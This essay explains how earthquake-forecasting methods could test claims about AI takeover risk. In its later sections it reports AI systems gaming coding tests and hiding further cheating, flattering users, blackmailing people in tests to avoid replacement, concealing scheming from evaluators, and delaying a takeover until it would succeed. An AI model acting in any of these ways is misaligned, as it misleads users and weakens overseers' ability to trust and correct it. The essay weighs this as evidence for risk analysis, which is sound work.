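# Testing claims about AI catastrophes that can happen only once: methods from earthquake and volcano forecasting

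## Why a single event cannot test a probability

Seismologists and volcanologists forecast events that nobody can stage. Large earthquakes on the same fault may be many centuries apart, but people have to decide this year where to build and what to reinforce. In the 1960s and 1970s, governments in the United States, China, Japan and the Soviet Union paid for large programmes to predict earthquakes, partly by looking for changes in the ground that come before them. *The complex dynamics of earthquake fault systems* (Rundle, Stein and colleagues, 2021) describes the search for such changes as generally unsuccessful to date. In the process, however, earth scientists developed methods for testing forecasts.

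Researchers who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a related problem. Some argue that AI systems could gain power that humans cannot take back, an outcome known as AI takeover, while others think this is very unlikely. No takeover has happened, nobody can run one as an experiment, and if one did happen, the evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

### Two senses of "only once"

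A magnitude 9 earthquake may strike a given coast only once in living memory. It has no precedent for the people who live there, but other people survive it, engineers study the wreckage, and governments can rewrite their building codes before the next one. After an earthquake killed more than 300 people around the Italian city of L'Aquila in April 2009, the Italian government appointed the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting to review the science. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), compares two earthquakes from early 2010. The magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti caused immense destruction in a region where scientists had expected large earthquakes but builders had not prepared for them. The magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released some 500 times as much energy but did far less damage for its size, in large part because Chile enforces strict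 seismic standards.

An irreversible AI takeover would happen only once, and it would also leave nobody able to act on the lesson. Humanity might be extinct, or people might survive and understand what had gone wrong but have no power to do anything about it.

### Forecasts, predictions and warning signs

A forecast is a stated probability that an event of a given size will happen in a given place and period. A prediction is a statement that a specified event will happen in a specified place and period, with either no probability attached or a very high one. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the example of a forecast is a 30% chance of a magnitude 6 or larger earthquake near Los Angeles within ten years, and the example of a prediction is a magnitude 6.5 earthquake in San Francisco at 10:30 on a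 named morning. Usage varies a little. The US Geological Survey page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* mostly uses "forecast" for aftershocks and calls the long-run figures "probabilities".

An agency can err by warning of an event that doesn't happen (a false alarm) or by failing to warn of one that does (a miss). It can reduce its misses by warning more readily, but it will then issue more false alarms. The probability of a large earthquake over days or weeks is almost always low, and the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting points out that at least one of the two error rates will then be high, whatever threshold the agency sets for a warning.

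A forecast can also be correct but tell us little. An earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy next year is close to certain, so anyone who predicts one will look reliable. Testers therefore compare each new forecast with a reference model, a simple forecast that the new one must beat to show that it adds information. The reference model often uses the long-run average rate of earthquakes.

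A precursor is a measurable change that occurs more often before an event than at other times. Its value for forecasting depends on the base rate and the likelihood ratio. The base rate is how often the event happens in an ordinary period, before anyone considers a signal. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. USGS estimates that any given earthquake has about a 5% chance of being followed by a larger one nearby within a week. If some change in groundwater were four times as common when a larger earthquake is coming as when it is not, observing that change would raise the odds from 5:95 to 20:95, and the probability from 5% to about 17%. With a base rate of 0.1%, the same signal would raise the probability only to about 0.4%.

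Researchers can check a forecasting method in three ways, which differ in what the forecaster could have known:

- In a prospective test, they fix the forecast, the data source and the scoring rule before the outcome exists.
- In a retrospective test, they use past events whose outcomes the forecaster could already know.
- In a pseudo-prospective test, they use past events that they withheld from the model while building it.

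Zhang and colleagues call prospective testing the gold standard. Testing a model on withheld data is a decent substitute, but the people who design the model usually know the outcome already, and that knowledge can shape their choices without their noticing.

### Scoring a probability

A prediction is right or wrong. A 70% forecast is neither, whatever happens next, so testers need a score. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted one that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. The rule that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed is now called the Brier score. In its usual modern form it is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower is better. For a 70% forecast of rain:

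rain: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09; no rain: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

Testers then average the scores over all the forecasts. Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice the modern ones. He worked through ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. On the modern scale, the forecaster scored 0.095, while someone who gave a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.21.

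The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. For the same forecast:

rain: ln 0.7 = −0.36; no rain: ln 0.3 = −1.20

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by stating the true probability. They differ sharply for rare events. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) take a true probability of 0.1%, close to one estimate for a damaging earthquake near L'Aquila in the days before the 2009 disaster. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says the event is impossible does better on average than one who says 0.3%, because zero is nearer to 0.1% in absolute terms. Under the logarithmic score, the forecaster who says it is impossible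 scores minus infinity the first time it occurs. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the better choice where overconfidence could lead to deaths, which seems right for catastrophes.

A single outcome provides little information about a forecast's accuracy, whatever scoring rule is used. USGS's *Calculating the Earthquake Odds* describes how a working group of more than 100 specialists in 1999 put the probability of a magnitude 6.7 or larger earthquake in the San Francisco Bay region before 2030 at 70%, give or take 10 points. Suppose a rival forecast had been 95%. If the earthquake happens, the rival forecast scores better, but it gave the event only 0.95/0.70 ≈ 1.4 times the probability, which is little reason to prefer it.

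### Twenty-nine quiet warnings

The lower a probability is, the harder it is to test with a single event. Suppose an agency occasionally issues warnings and says each one means a 1% chance of disaster, roughly the level at which Japan issues some public earthquake advisories. A critic thinks the true figure is 10%. The agency issues a warning, and no disaster follows.

The quiet outcome had a probability of 0.99 on the agency's estimate and 0.90 on the critic's, so the likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. The critic will look wrong to the public, but the outcome barely changes the case for either side in a tenfold disagreement about the danger (0.01 against 0.10).

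Each further quiet warning adds only a little evidence against the critic's figure. If that figure is right and the warnings are independent, the probability of *n* quiet ones in a row is 0.9ⁿ. By a common convention, researchers reject a hypothesis when a result at least as extreme as the one they saw had less than a 5% chance under it. The probability is 0.052 after 28 quiet warnings and 0.047 after 29, so the agency would need 29 in a row to reject the critic's figure, which would take about 29 years at one warning a year.

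One disaster is much stronger evidence than one quiet warning. It is 0.10/0.01 = 10 times as probable on the critic's figure of 10% as on the agency's 1%, which is enough to offset about 24 quiet warnings. Even so, it doesn't prove the critic right. Someone who began by thinking the agency 20 times as likely as the critic to be correct would still favour the agency by two to one. Even if the agency's figure is exactly right, there is about a 25% chance of at least one disaster in a run of 29 warnings.

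A disaster provides much more evidence about a forecast than the frequent periods when nothing happens. A society that expects to survive its earthquakes can wait for that evidence, though it will suffer losses when they occur. If nobody can recover from a catastrophe, the critic's best evidence comes too late to use.

### Which AI catastrophes raise the problem

Most harms from AI, including some very large ones, are not like this, because people could recover and change course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes these harms from three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilisation that destroys the capacity to rebuild, and a lasting loss of human influence over the future, possibly while people live in material comfort. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes a similar distinction, using "strict" loss of control for harm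 that nobody can contain. AI takeover is one way to reach such an outcome, though *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans could lose control through AI-caused disruption alone, without any AI system gaining control.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) records no expert consensus on the likelihood of loss of control, which it defines as AI systems operating outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, judged that AI systems could not yet cause such a scenario. Computer Weekly reports that the review also found too little evidence to determine when or how they would become able to. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs, premise by premise, the case made by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that existential risks, unlike cybersecurity failures,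 allow no second chance. Others dispute that humanity gets only one try.

These endpoints are the hardest to test, and the lack of survivors is only part of the reason. No AI takeover has ever happened, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. The 29-warning calculation is also valid only if each warning carries the same risk, but developers keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones, so a year without a catastrophe under one generation of models is weak evidence about the next. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, a failure to recover within any finite period does not establish that the loss is permanent, so even people living under AI control could not confirm by observation that it would last forever.

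### Ways round the problem

Earth scientists get round the shortage of large events in four main ways, and each relies on an assumption that can fail.

Seismologists test many forecasts of small earthquakes instead of one forecast of a large one. In an active region, the number of earthquakes falls about tenfold with each step up in magnitude, so there are roughly 10,000 of magnitude 2 for each one of magnitude 6. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) describes an experiment in which seismologists divided Italy and its surroundings into 8,993 cells and used each model to forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above in each cell. Most cells have no earthquakes, so even thousands of them may not be enough to distinguish between two forecasts. Serafini and colleagues compared a forecast of a 0.1% chance of an earthquake per cell with one a third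 as high, over 10,000 cells. The scores favoured the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells had an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than 2 did. If the higher forecast is correct, about 10 cells will have an earthquake, and the test will favour that forecast only about one time in five. Most of the time, it will be inconclusive. Success in forecasting small earthquakes also carries over to large ones only if both arise in the same way.

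Forecasters also pool data from similar places. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting cites estimates that the more active faults in the Abruzzo region around L'Aquila each produce a large earthquake every 500 to 2,000 years. That is too long to wait to test a forecast on a single fault, but a hundred such faults would produce between 5 and 20 large earthquakes in a century, enough to begin checking a forecast if the faults are alike.

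Longer records add earlier earthquakes to the sample. Instruments cover about the last hundred years, which is less than the usual gap between large earthquakes on most active faults. Written accounts in a country like Italy go back one or two thousand years, and traces of ancient ruptures in the soil and rock go back further on some faults, but both become less accurate and less complete with age. In a short record, random events can look like a pattern. Rundle and colleagues compare this to flipping a coin, which will produce some impressive-looking runs if repeated enough times.

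Finally, researchers test the links of a causal chain separately. A seismic hazard estimate combines the probability that a fault ruptures with the probability that the resulting shaking at a given site exceeds some level. Engineers can study the shaking in every moderate earthquake that instruments record, without waiting for a great one. Sienicki and Sienicki propose the same approach for AI. Because an experiment cannot end in extinction, they would have researchers use repeated trials to estimate how often people detect a specified dangerous behaviour while there is still time to respond, how often intervention succeeds after detection, and how often essential services recover after a specified disruption. The final estimate of existential risk would still depend on assumptions about steps that nobody has observed, and researchers can only argue for those assumptions.

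## Whether arguments for AI takeover can be tested

Like arguments for AI takeover, some arguments in earth science are about events that nobody has seen. Seismologists used the regular spacing of past earthquakes at Parkfield, California, to predict when the next one would happen, so anyone could check their argument. Arguments for AI takeover rarely include dates, but people can still check whether the underlying theory implies anything about today's AI systems. They can also work out how much to believe a conclusion when the reasoning behind it may be wrong.

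### Tested before, needed after

The best-known argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, starts from the fact that developers train AI systems instead of writing down their goals. Training uses gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network towards whatever scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares think this produces odd drives that lead to good behaviour in training but different behaviour when circumstances change. They compare it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control.

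Their claim about testing is separate, and someone more optimistic about training could accept it. While an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, engineers can make mistakes and correct them. Once they have built a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), their method of aligning it, meaning giving it the goals they intended, must already work. The later AI also has the option of defeating humanity, which the earlier one lacked. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, compares this to vetting a colleague called Bob for the post of national dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so the test tells you little about what he would do with an army.

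Engineers might try to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could seize power, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this tests only AIs dumb enough to fall for the trick. Engineers might instead try to read the AI's internal states, but they would then need a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory on a superintelligence. A long run of success also doesn't guarantee that a theory will hold in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made very accurate predictions for centuries, and the only signs that it would fail at speeds near that of light were small anomalies, such as an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

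The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a narrower version of the point in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. If people's safety depends on an AI refusing a real chance to take control, they must risk a takeover to test whether it will refuse.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) call the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable" because it makes no testable predictions about earlier systems. They accept that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that a murderous superintelligence already exists. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by acknowledging that critics think their work will destroy the world.

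Part of Barnett and colleagues' complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about alignment long before chatbots, did not foresee that AI this fluent would be so easy to make friendly. When it turned out to be friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares maintained that their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's home-made cookies are part of a plot to poison the office. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence of a plot.

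Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly, so they expect developers to get something much closer to what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer, which is that training acts on behaviour, and several different motives can produce the same good behaviour. Developers can therefore have fine control over the parameters without knowing which motive they have produced.

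Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between the time before AI could take over and the time after. They expect a period when AI, like Microsoft, would be hard to switch off but unable to take over the world. People would then see problems and correct them, as they did with cars and planes. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone "solving" alignment, because the company released models, noticed faults and patched them.

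### How far the replies go

Defenders of the argument can answer the demand for earlier predictions by pointing out that opposing views may predict the same thing until the decisive event. Suppose an engineer believes that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry, and her colleague believes it will hold. Both expect every car to cross safely, so a thousand safe crossings by cars would not favour either view, but it would be silly to call the engineer's claim unscientific for that reason.

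That is correct, but the engineer can point to other bridges that fell down when she calculated they would, and nobody has a similar record for superintelligences. So the lack of distinctive early predictions is not evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, but it leaves them with much less support than they need for a conclusion as confident as their title.

Defenders also say that the charge applies equally to the other side. They argue that misbehaving chatbots cannot refute the claim that a superintelligence would be safe if friendly ones cannot refute the claim that it would kill everyone. The two claims are not quite alike logically, because a takeover would refute the claim of safety outright, whereas someone who expects a takeover "eventually" can always say that it hasn't happened yet. Still, decades of living alongside a harmless superintelligence would count heavily against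 the book, which is about what happens if anyone builds one. But people would have to decide whether to build a superintelligence before they could observe either outcome.

The dispute over intermediate stages is harder. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, debated it with critics in the discussion of his post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his version of the analogy, many generations of Bob do an intern's work, then manage teams, then perhaps run a real town and a real province, and people learn something at each stage. He finds it very unlikely that every Bob would hide its intentions perfectly while still failing at ordinary tasks. He thinks that if humanity fails, it will have missed many chances to succeed.

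One critic replied that even if progress is gradual, there must still be a shift from failures people can learn from to a failure that kills them. Another agreed that the two situations differ but said the difference need not matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

A third commenter's example shows how steady progress could produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try only when the chance reaches 23%. For 22 days its developers see nothing wrong, and on day 23 it attempts a takeover. Barak objected that there would be many copies of many companies' models, so some would probably act early and get caught. One of his co-authors on a study of scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) was less hopeful. Models are getting better at recognising tests, and companies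 train against whatever misbehaviour they find, so the co-author expects the observed rate of scheming to fall towards zero and to look like progress whether or not models have stopped scheming.

A blogger writing as S.K. similarly argues in a reply to the Mechanize essay that an AI that cannot take over has no reason to try. This weakens the comparison with the cookies. A colleague who wanted to poison the office could do it today, so each harmless batch is some evidence of good intentions, but a current AI that wanted to take over the world would gain nothing from a failed attempt.

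Intermediate stages are still valuable because they give people time to practise, which lowers the probability that the last step fails, even though that step remains untested. In the discussion of *The Problem*, another statement of the case for extreme danger, one commenter guessed that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make takeover about three times less likely.

### Four observations and three theories

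Present-day evidence can distinguish between two theories only if their predictions about the present differ, and in this debate they often do not. *Why They Disagree* examined 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that opposing guests rarely disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers the catastrophic risks overstated, while Yampolskiy considers control impossible in the long run. They agree about the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast it will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

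Even so, both sides appeal to the behaviour of chatbots. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares list alarming incidents, which they say fit a theory of "alien drives" and count against the theory that it is easy to make AIs nice. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* describes the alien-drives theory as the worry that training leaves a mix of strange, inhuman motives that happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour until conditions change. Barnett and colleagues propose a different rival, "human drives", in which models learn from human writing and pick up human vices along with decency.

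The choice of rival matters a lot. The table gives illustrative probabilities for four observations. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Observation | If drives are alien | If AIs are easy to make nice | If drives are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are friendly in ordinary use | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Models cheat on coding tasks | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
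| Chatbots flatter users | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Models blackmail people in contrived tests | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

**Friendly chatbots.** Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI with alien drives and an AI that wants to help would both be helpful in typical cases. If so, friendliness is almost no evidence either way. But if Barnett and colleagues are right about the record, someone who held the theory before chatbots existed should have been at least a little surprised. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* adds that models have stayed "really nice" even as developers have applied more reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which the classic argument for takeover implies should make them worse. The pessimistic *Foom & Doom 2* accepts this as some evidence about current models but expects future ones to be different. The table's figures give a likelihood ratio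 of about 1.4 in favour of the easy theory.

Millions of friendly conversations come from a few models that companies trained in similar ways. They are much closer to a handful of independent observations than to millions, so it would be wrong to multiply that ratio once for each conversation. A chatbot's own assurances count for even less, because its developers trained it to give them.

**Cheating.** In February 2025, users found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet often faked solutions to hard coding problems, for instance by returning the answers that a test expected. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot. The worry that a system would pursue a badly specified reward was in print by 2016, so this counts as a success for people who held it. On the table's figures, the cheating favours alien drives over the easy theory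 by three to one. It does little to separate alien drives from human ones, since students and employees cheat too. Researchers can also expect cheating without expecting a takeover. Barnett and colleagues, for example, count it among the most plausible future risks.

**Sycophancy.** A 2025 update made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. The alien and human theories both predict that training on people's approval will produce flattery, so this case barely helps to distinguish them. Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on cases where chatbots reinforced users' delusions, because the same models, if asked, will answer that doing so is harmful. This is decent evidence that a model's ability to identify harmful behavior does not ensure that it avoids it.

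There is also evidence that developers correct faults by trial and error. S.K., who is not an optimist, notes that Kimi K2 induced delusions least often of the models in an August 2025 comparison. Its developers had trained it on tasks with checkable answers and on its own critiques, rather than on what pleased people. If a change of training method can reduce a fault that much, developers are learning something from their failures.

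Some models have blackmailed people in artificial scenarios where their developers were about to replace or alter them. This too resembles a prediction that came true, since theorists had long argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. But the testers built the scenarios to find such behaviour, and the harder people search, the more likely they are to find one bad case even in a mostly well-behaved model. The table therefore gives the easy theory 0.30 rather than something close to zero. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story.

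Multiplying the four ratios gives about 13 to 1 for alien drives over the theory that AIs are easy to make nice, but only about 1.2 to 1 for alien drives over human drives. Multiplying assumes that the observations are independent, but cheating and flattery may both result from models learning to please whoever grades them. Leaving out flattery lowers the 13 to about 6. The figures also have the usual weakness of a retrospective test.

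The evidence therefore counts against the idea that AIs will easily turn out nice, but it is very weak evidence on whether their drives will be alien or human-like. Even human-like drives may not make an AI safe. Barnett and colleagues argue that anyone willing to create superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs with similar morals, but S.K. replies that people with ordinary human drives have committed genocide.

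More importantly, none of the four observations shows what an AI would do with a real opportunity to take over. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that in catastrophe arguments generally, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. A 13 to 1 ratio about the character of a model's drives therefore cannot be used as the ratio for takeover.

Better tests would need sharper disagreements, and the discussion of Barak's post contains one. Barak expects failures to grow in size well before any AI could take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, expects progress to be continuous but too fast for that gradual growth in failures. He does not expect an AI to seize its developer's data centre and get caught before some AI is able to take over. Such an incident would be a warning shot, a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a much larger danger, and it would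 favour Barak's view. If no such incident occurred, that would favour Kokotajlo's view only weakly, because there would also be none if AI were safe.

Another participant said he would be more hopeful if he saw models that almost never fail on safety tasks within their abilities. A fellow commenter warned that researchers who try to reduce a failure rate to zero tend to mistake a lower rate for a solution.

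### Allowing for a flawed argument

When an argument cannot be tested directly, people can at least allow for the possibility that it is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to do this for risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes. Its test case is the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could destroy the Earth.

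Suppose that a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X stand for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first product is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues take a solid-looking report with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and assume that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe:

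P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The answer is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the report's figure would change almost nothing. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. If the reasoning behind such a number had even a one in a million chance of being wrong, and the risk of disaster if it was wrong were one in a million, the probability of disaster would be about 10⁻¹².

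The chance that an argument is flawed is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail because its background theory is wrong, its model leaves out something important, or somebody miscalculated. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 after one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

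It may seem that doubt about an argument could just as easily lower the estimate as raise it. For a one in a billion estimate it can't do so by much, because there is almost no room below. Ord and colleagues note that the effect reverses for estimates close to certainty, and many arguments for AI takeover are of that kind. Take an argument that makes takeover 95% likely if it is sound. Give it an even chance of being sound, and suppose that the risk is 5% if it is not:

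P(X) = (0.95 × 0.5) + (0.05 × 0.5) = 0.50

A reader can give an argument an even chance of being sound and still think each step is probably correct. An argument with three independent steps, each 80% likely to be correct, has about a 51% chance of being sound.

The doubt nearly halves the estimate, to 50%, which is still an enormous risk. Someone who gives the argument only a 10% chance of being sound gets an estimate of 14%. To get below 1%, a sceptic has to be about 99% sure that the argument fails, and almost as sure that nothing else would lead to a takeover. Finding one weak step, as Barnett and colleagues may have done with the evolution analogy, is a good reason to lower P(A), but not enough to justify ignoring the risk.

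More arguments for takeover strengthen the case if they are independent. If two such arguments each have a 50% chance of being sound, there is a 75% chance that at least one is, and the estimate rises from 50% to about 73%. But many arguments for takeover share a premise, usually that training produces goals nobody chose, and they all fail if it is false. Safety arguments that all assume developers will notice problems in time would likewise fail together if that assumption is false.

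To use the formula, people have to judge how likely an argument is to be sound, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ widely. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is normal. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials to rely on either, and somebody still had to decide whether to launch. The paper also considers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that a big enough imagined disaster could justify almost any precaution, even if the disaster is extremely unlikely. The objection has little force here, because the probabilities people give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

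Theoretical arguments can support claims about AI takeover, as they do claims about earthquakes, but the support is much weaker. A seismologist's claim about one fault draws on theories checked against thousands of earthquakes elsewhere, while theories of how training shapes an AI's motives have a short record and few distinctive successes. *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* suggests a way to build a better record. Developers would predict how each new ability will change a model's behaviour, check the prediction method against past models, and move only to slightly more capable systems. The last step would still be untested, but it would be smaller. For now, arguments can show that takeover deserves serious attention, but they cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% one.

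## Warning signs found by looking back

After a large earthquake, researchers often search the records for anything unusual that came before it. They have reported changes in groundwater, radon gas, electric currents in the ground, animal behaviour and the rate of small earthquakes. This kind of search takes little effort, because the data already exist, and is a good source of ideas. But it also makes coincidences look like precursors, and AI companies run the same risk when they search their logs after an incident.

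### How hindsight misleads

One problem is that researchers can check many things. Suppose they examine 20 independent measurements unrelated to earthquakes, each with a 5% chance of looking unusual in any given week. The chance that at least one looks unusual in the week before an earthquake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Researchers can also vary the length of the period, the distance from the earthquake and the size of change that counts as unusual, so they may make hundreds of comparisons without keeping track.

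Researchers who look for warning signs after an earthquake know where and when it happened, which affects what they notice. If radon rose in a well 80 km away ten days before the earthquake, they may report it as a precursor. If it had risen in a different well a month before, they might have reported that instead.

The most serious omission is usually how often the signal appeared and nothing followed. Suppose a signal appears before 80% of a region's large earthquakes and in 5% of ordinary weeks, and that a large earthquake happens in one week out of 5,000, or about once a century. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16, so the signal raises the odds from 1:4,999 to 16:4,999. The probability of a large earthquake is still only about 0.3%, up from 0.02%.

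Over 25,000 weeks, or nearly 500 years, this region would have about five large earthquakes, and the signal would come before four of them. It would also appear in about 1,250 weeks with no earthquake. Anyone who studied only the earthquakes would find a precursor that worked four times out of five. But the signal would mean an even chance of an earthquake only if it appeared in about one in 6,250 of the weeks without one.

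An apparent warning sign can depend on which earthquakes are included. *Pre-Seismic Quiescence Detected by K–R Critical Slowing-Down Indicators* (Pasupuleti, 2026) reports that an index of how much earthquake magnitudes vary fell by about 20% in the two weeks before 41 large earthquakes in Japan and 58 in Chile. Each had a magnitude of 6 or more and came at least 60 days after the previous one. The drop disappeared when the analysis included all 303 earthquakes of that size in Japan and all 230 in Chile.

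Pasupuleti may have had a good reason to leave periods full of aftershocks out of the selected days, since aftershocks raise the index. But the selected days were compared with nearly all other days, including many within 60 days of a large earthquake. The index could therefore be lower in any quiet period, whether or not an earthquake is coming. A fairer comparison would use quiet periods that ended without one. A related index also did little better than chance on Japanese data that Pasupuleti had held back. Given one case followed by a sizeable earthquake and one that wasn't, it ranked the first higher 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

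### Two hours before ninety earthquakes

A more careful search led to one of the most widely discussed precursor claims of recent years, which Bletery and Nocquet first published in *Science* in 2023 and defended in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?* (2024). In laboratory experiments, faults begin to slide slowly just before they rupture. If real faults do the same, the ground nearby should move very slightly before an earthquake, but too little for a single GPS station to detect.

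Bletery and Nocquet therefore added up the records from many stations. They took every usable GPS record within 500 km of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more, for the 48 hours before it. This gave them 3,026 station records from 90 earthquakes, with a position every five minutes. For each station they worked out which way the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip, and then calculated:

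S(t) = Σ u(t) · g / σ²

Here u(t) is the movement the station recorded, g is the movement expected from slow slip, and σ is the station's noise level. The product u · g is positive when the two movements point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. Random errors should mostly cancel in the sum, while movement from real slip should add up.

The total fluctuated for 46 hours, then climbed in the last two, as it would if the faults had started to slide faster and faster. The average of the final 110 minutes was 1.82 times the highest earlier peak. Bletery and Nocquet then repeated the calculation for 100,000 sets of records from random times, a check that many precursor studies leave out. Only 0.3% of the sets had a ratio as high. Only 0.03% had both a ratio that high and an equally long unbroken rise, but they now consider the length of the rise a poor measure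 because it changes drastically with the amount of smoothing.

The geologist Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard were able to reanalyse the data soon after publication because Bletery and Nocquet had released their data and code. GPS stations in the same region track the same satellites through much the same atmosphere, so their measurements share some errors. *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?* (Owen, 2023) reports that the two-hour signal vanished when Bradley and Hubbard removed these shared errors.

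Bletery and Nocquet confirmed this. For the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations, they averaged the records from stations more than 200 km away, where they expected little real movement, and subtracted that average from every station's record. This removed the rise, and adding up the shared noise alone produced a similar one.

Bletery and Nocquet reply that the filter may also remove real movement. Stations more than 200 km away each record very little slip, but there are so many that together they would contribute about 30% of the expected signal. To test the filter, Bletery and Nocquet added an artificial slip signal to real GPS noise from between 48 and 24 hours before each earthquake. The filter erased the artificial signal too. It can therefore hide real slip, but with noise from other periods, it usually made the artificial signal easier to see.

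Their better evidence is the pattern of movement. The rise is strongest when they assume slip at the true location of each earthquake, and it disappears when they move the assumed locations 100 km away. It also largely depends on assuming roughly the right direction of slip. There is no obvious reason why shared noise would match either the location or the direction. However, when they shuffled the expected movements among the stations for each earthquake, 6.5% of the shuffles gave a ratio at least as high as the real one, which misses the usual 5% threshold. The typical shuffled ratio was also high enough that they accept noise probably accounts for a significant part of the signal.

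There are also fewer independent cases than the figure of 90 suggests. Three well-recorded earthquakes supply 39% of the expected signal, and the rise becomes much weaker without them. Bletery and Nocquet had separately reported an unusual oscillation before one of the three, the magnitude 9 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, but they have withdrawn that claim and now attribute the oscillation to noise.

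The signal may be real, but there is too little evidence to treat it as established. New earthquakes could settle the question if researchers choose the filter, the time window and the measure of success before they look at the data. Bletery and Nocquet have added 19 earthquakes, and the ratio rose from 1.82 to 2.1, which is mildly encouraging. But that total includes the original 90, and a stricter test would score only earthquakes that happened after the first study. The original data set covered about 20 years, so it could take a decade or two to collect another 90, though GPS networks have grown.

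Other data could help sooner. All the results so far use positions calculated by one laboratory in Nevada, so an independent analysis of the raw GPS data would show whether they depend on that laboratory's processing. Researchers could also move an antenna by a known amount to check that a sudden jump does not contaminate the positions calculated for the minutes before it. Strainmeters, which measure tiny deformations of rock, could help researchers look for the same slip without GPS errors, especially if placed close to faults or on the seabed.

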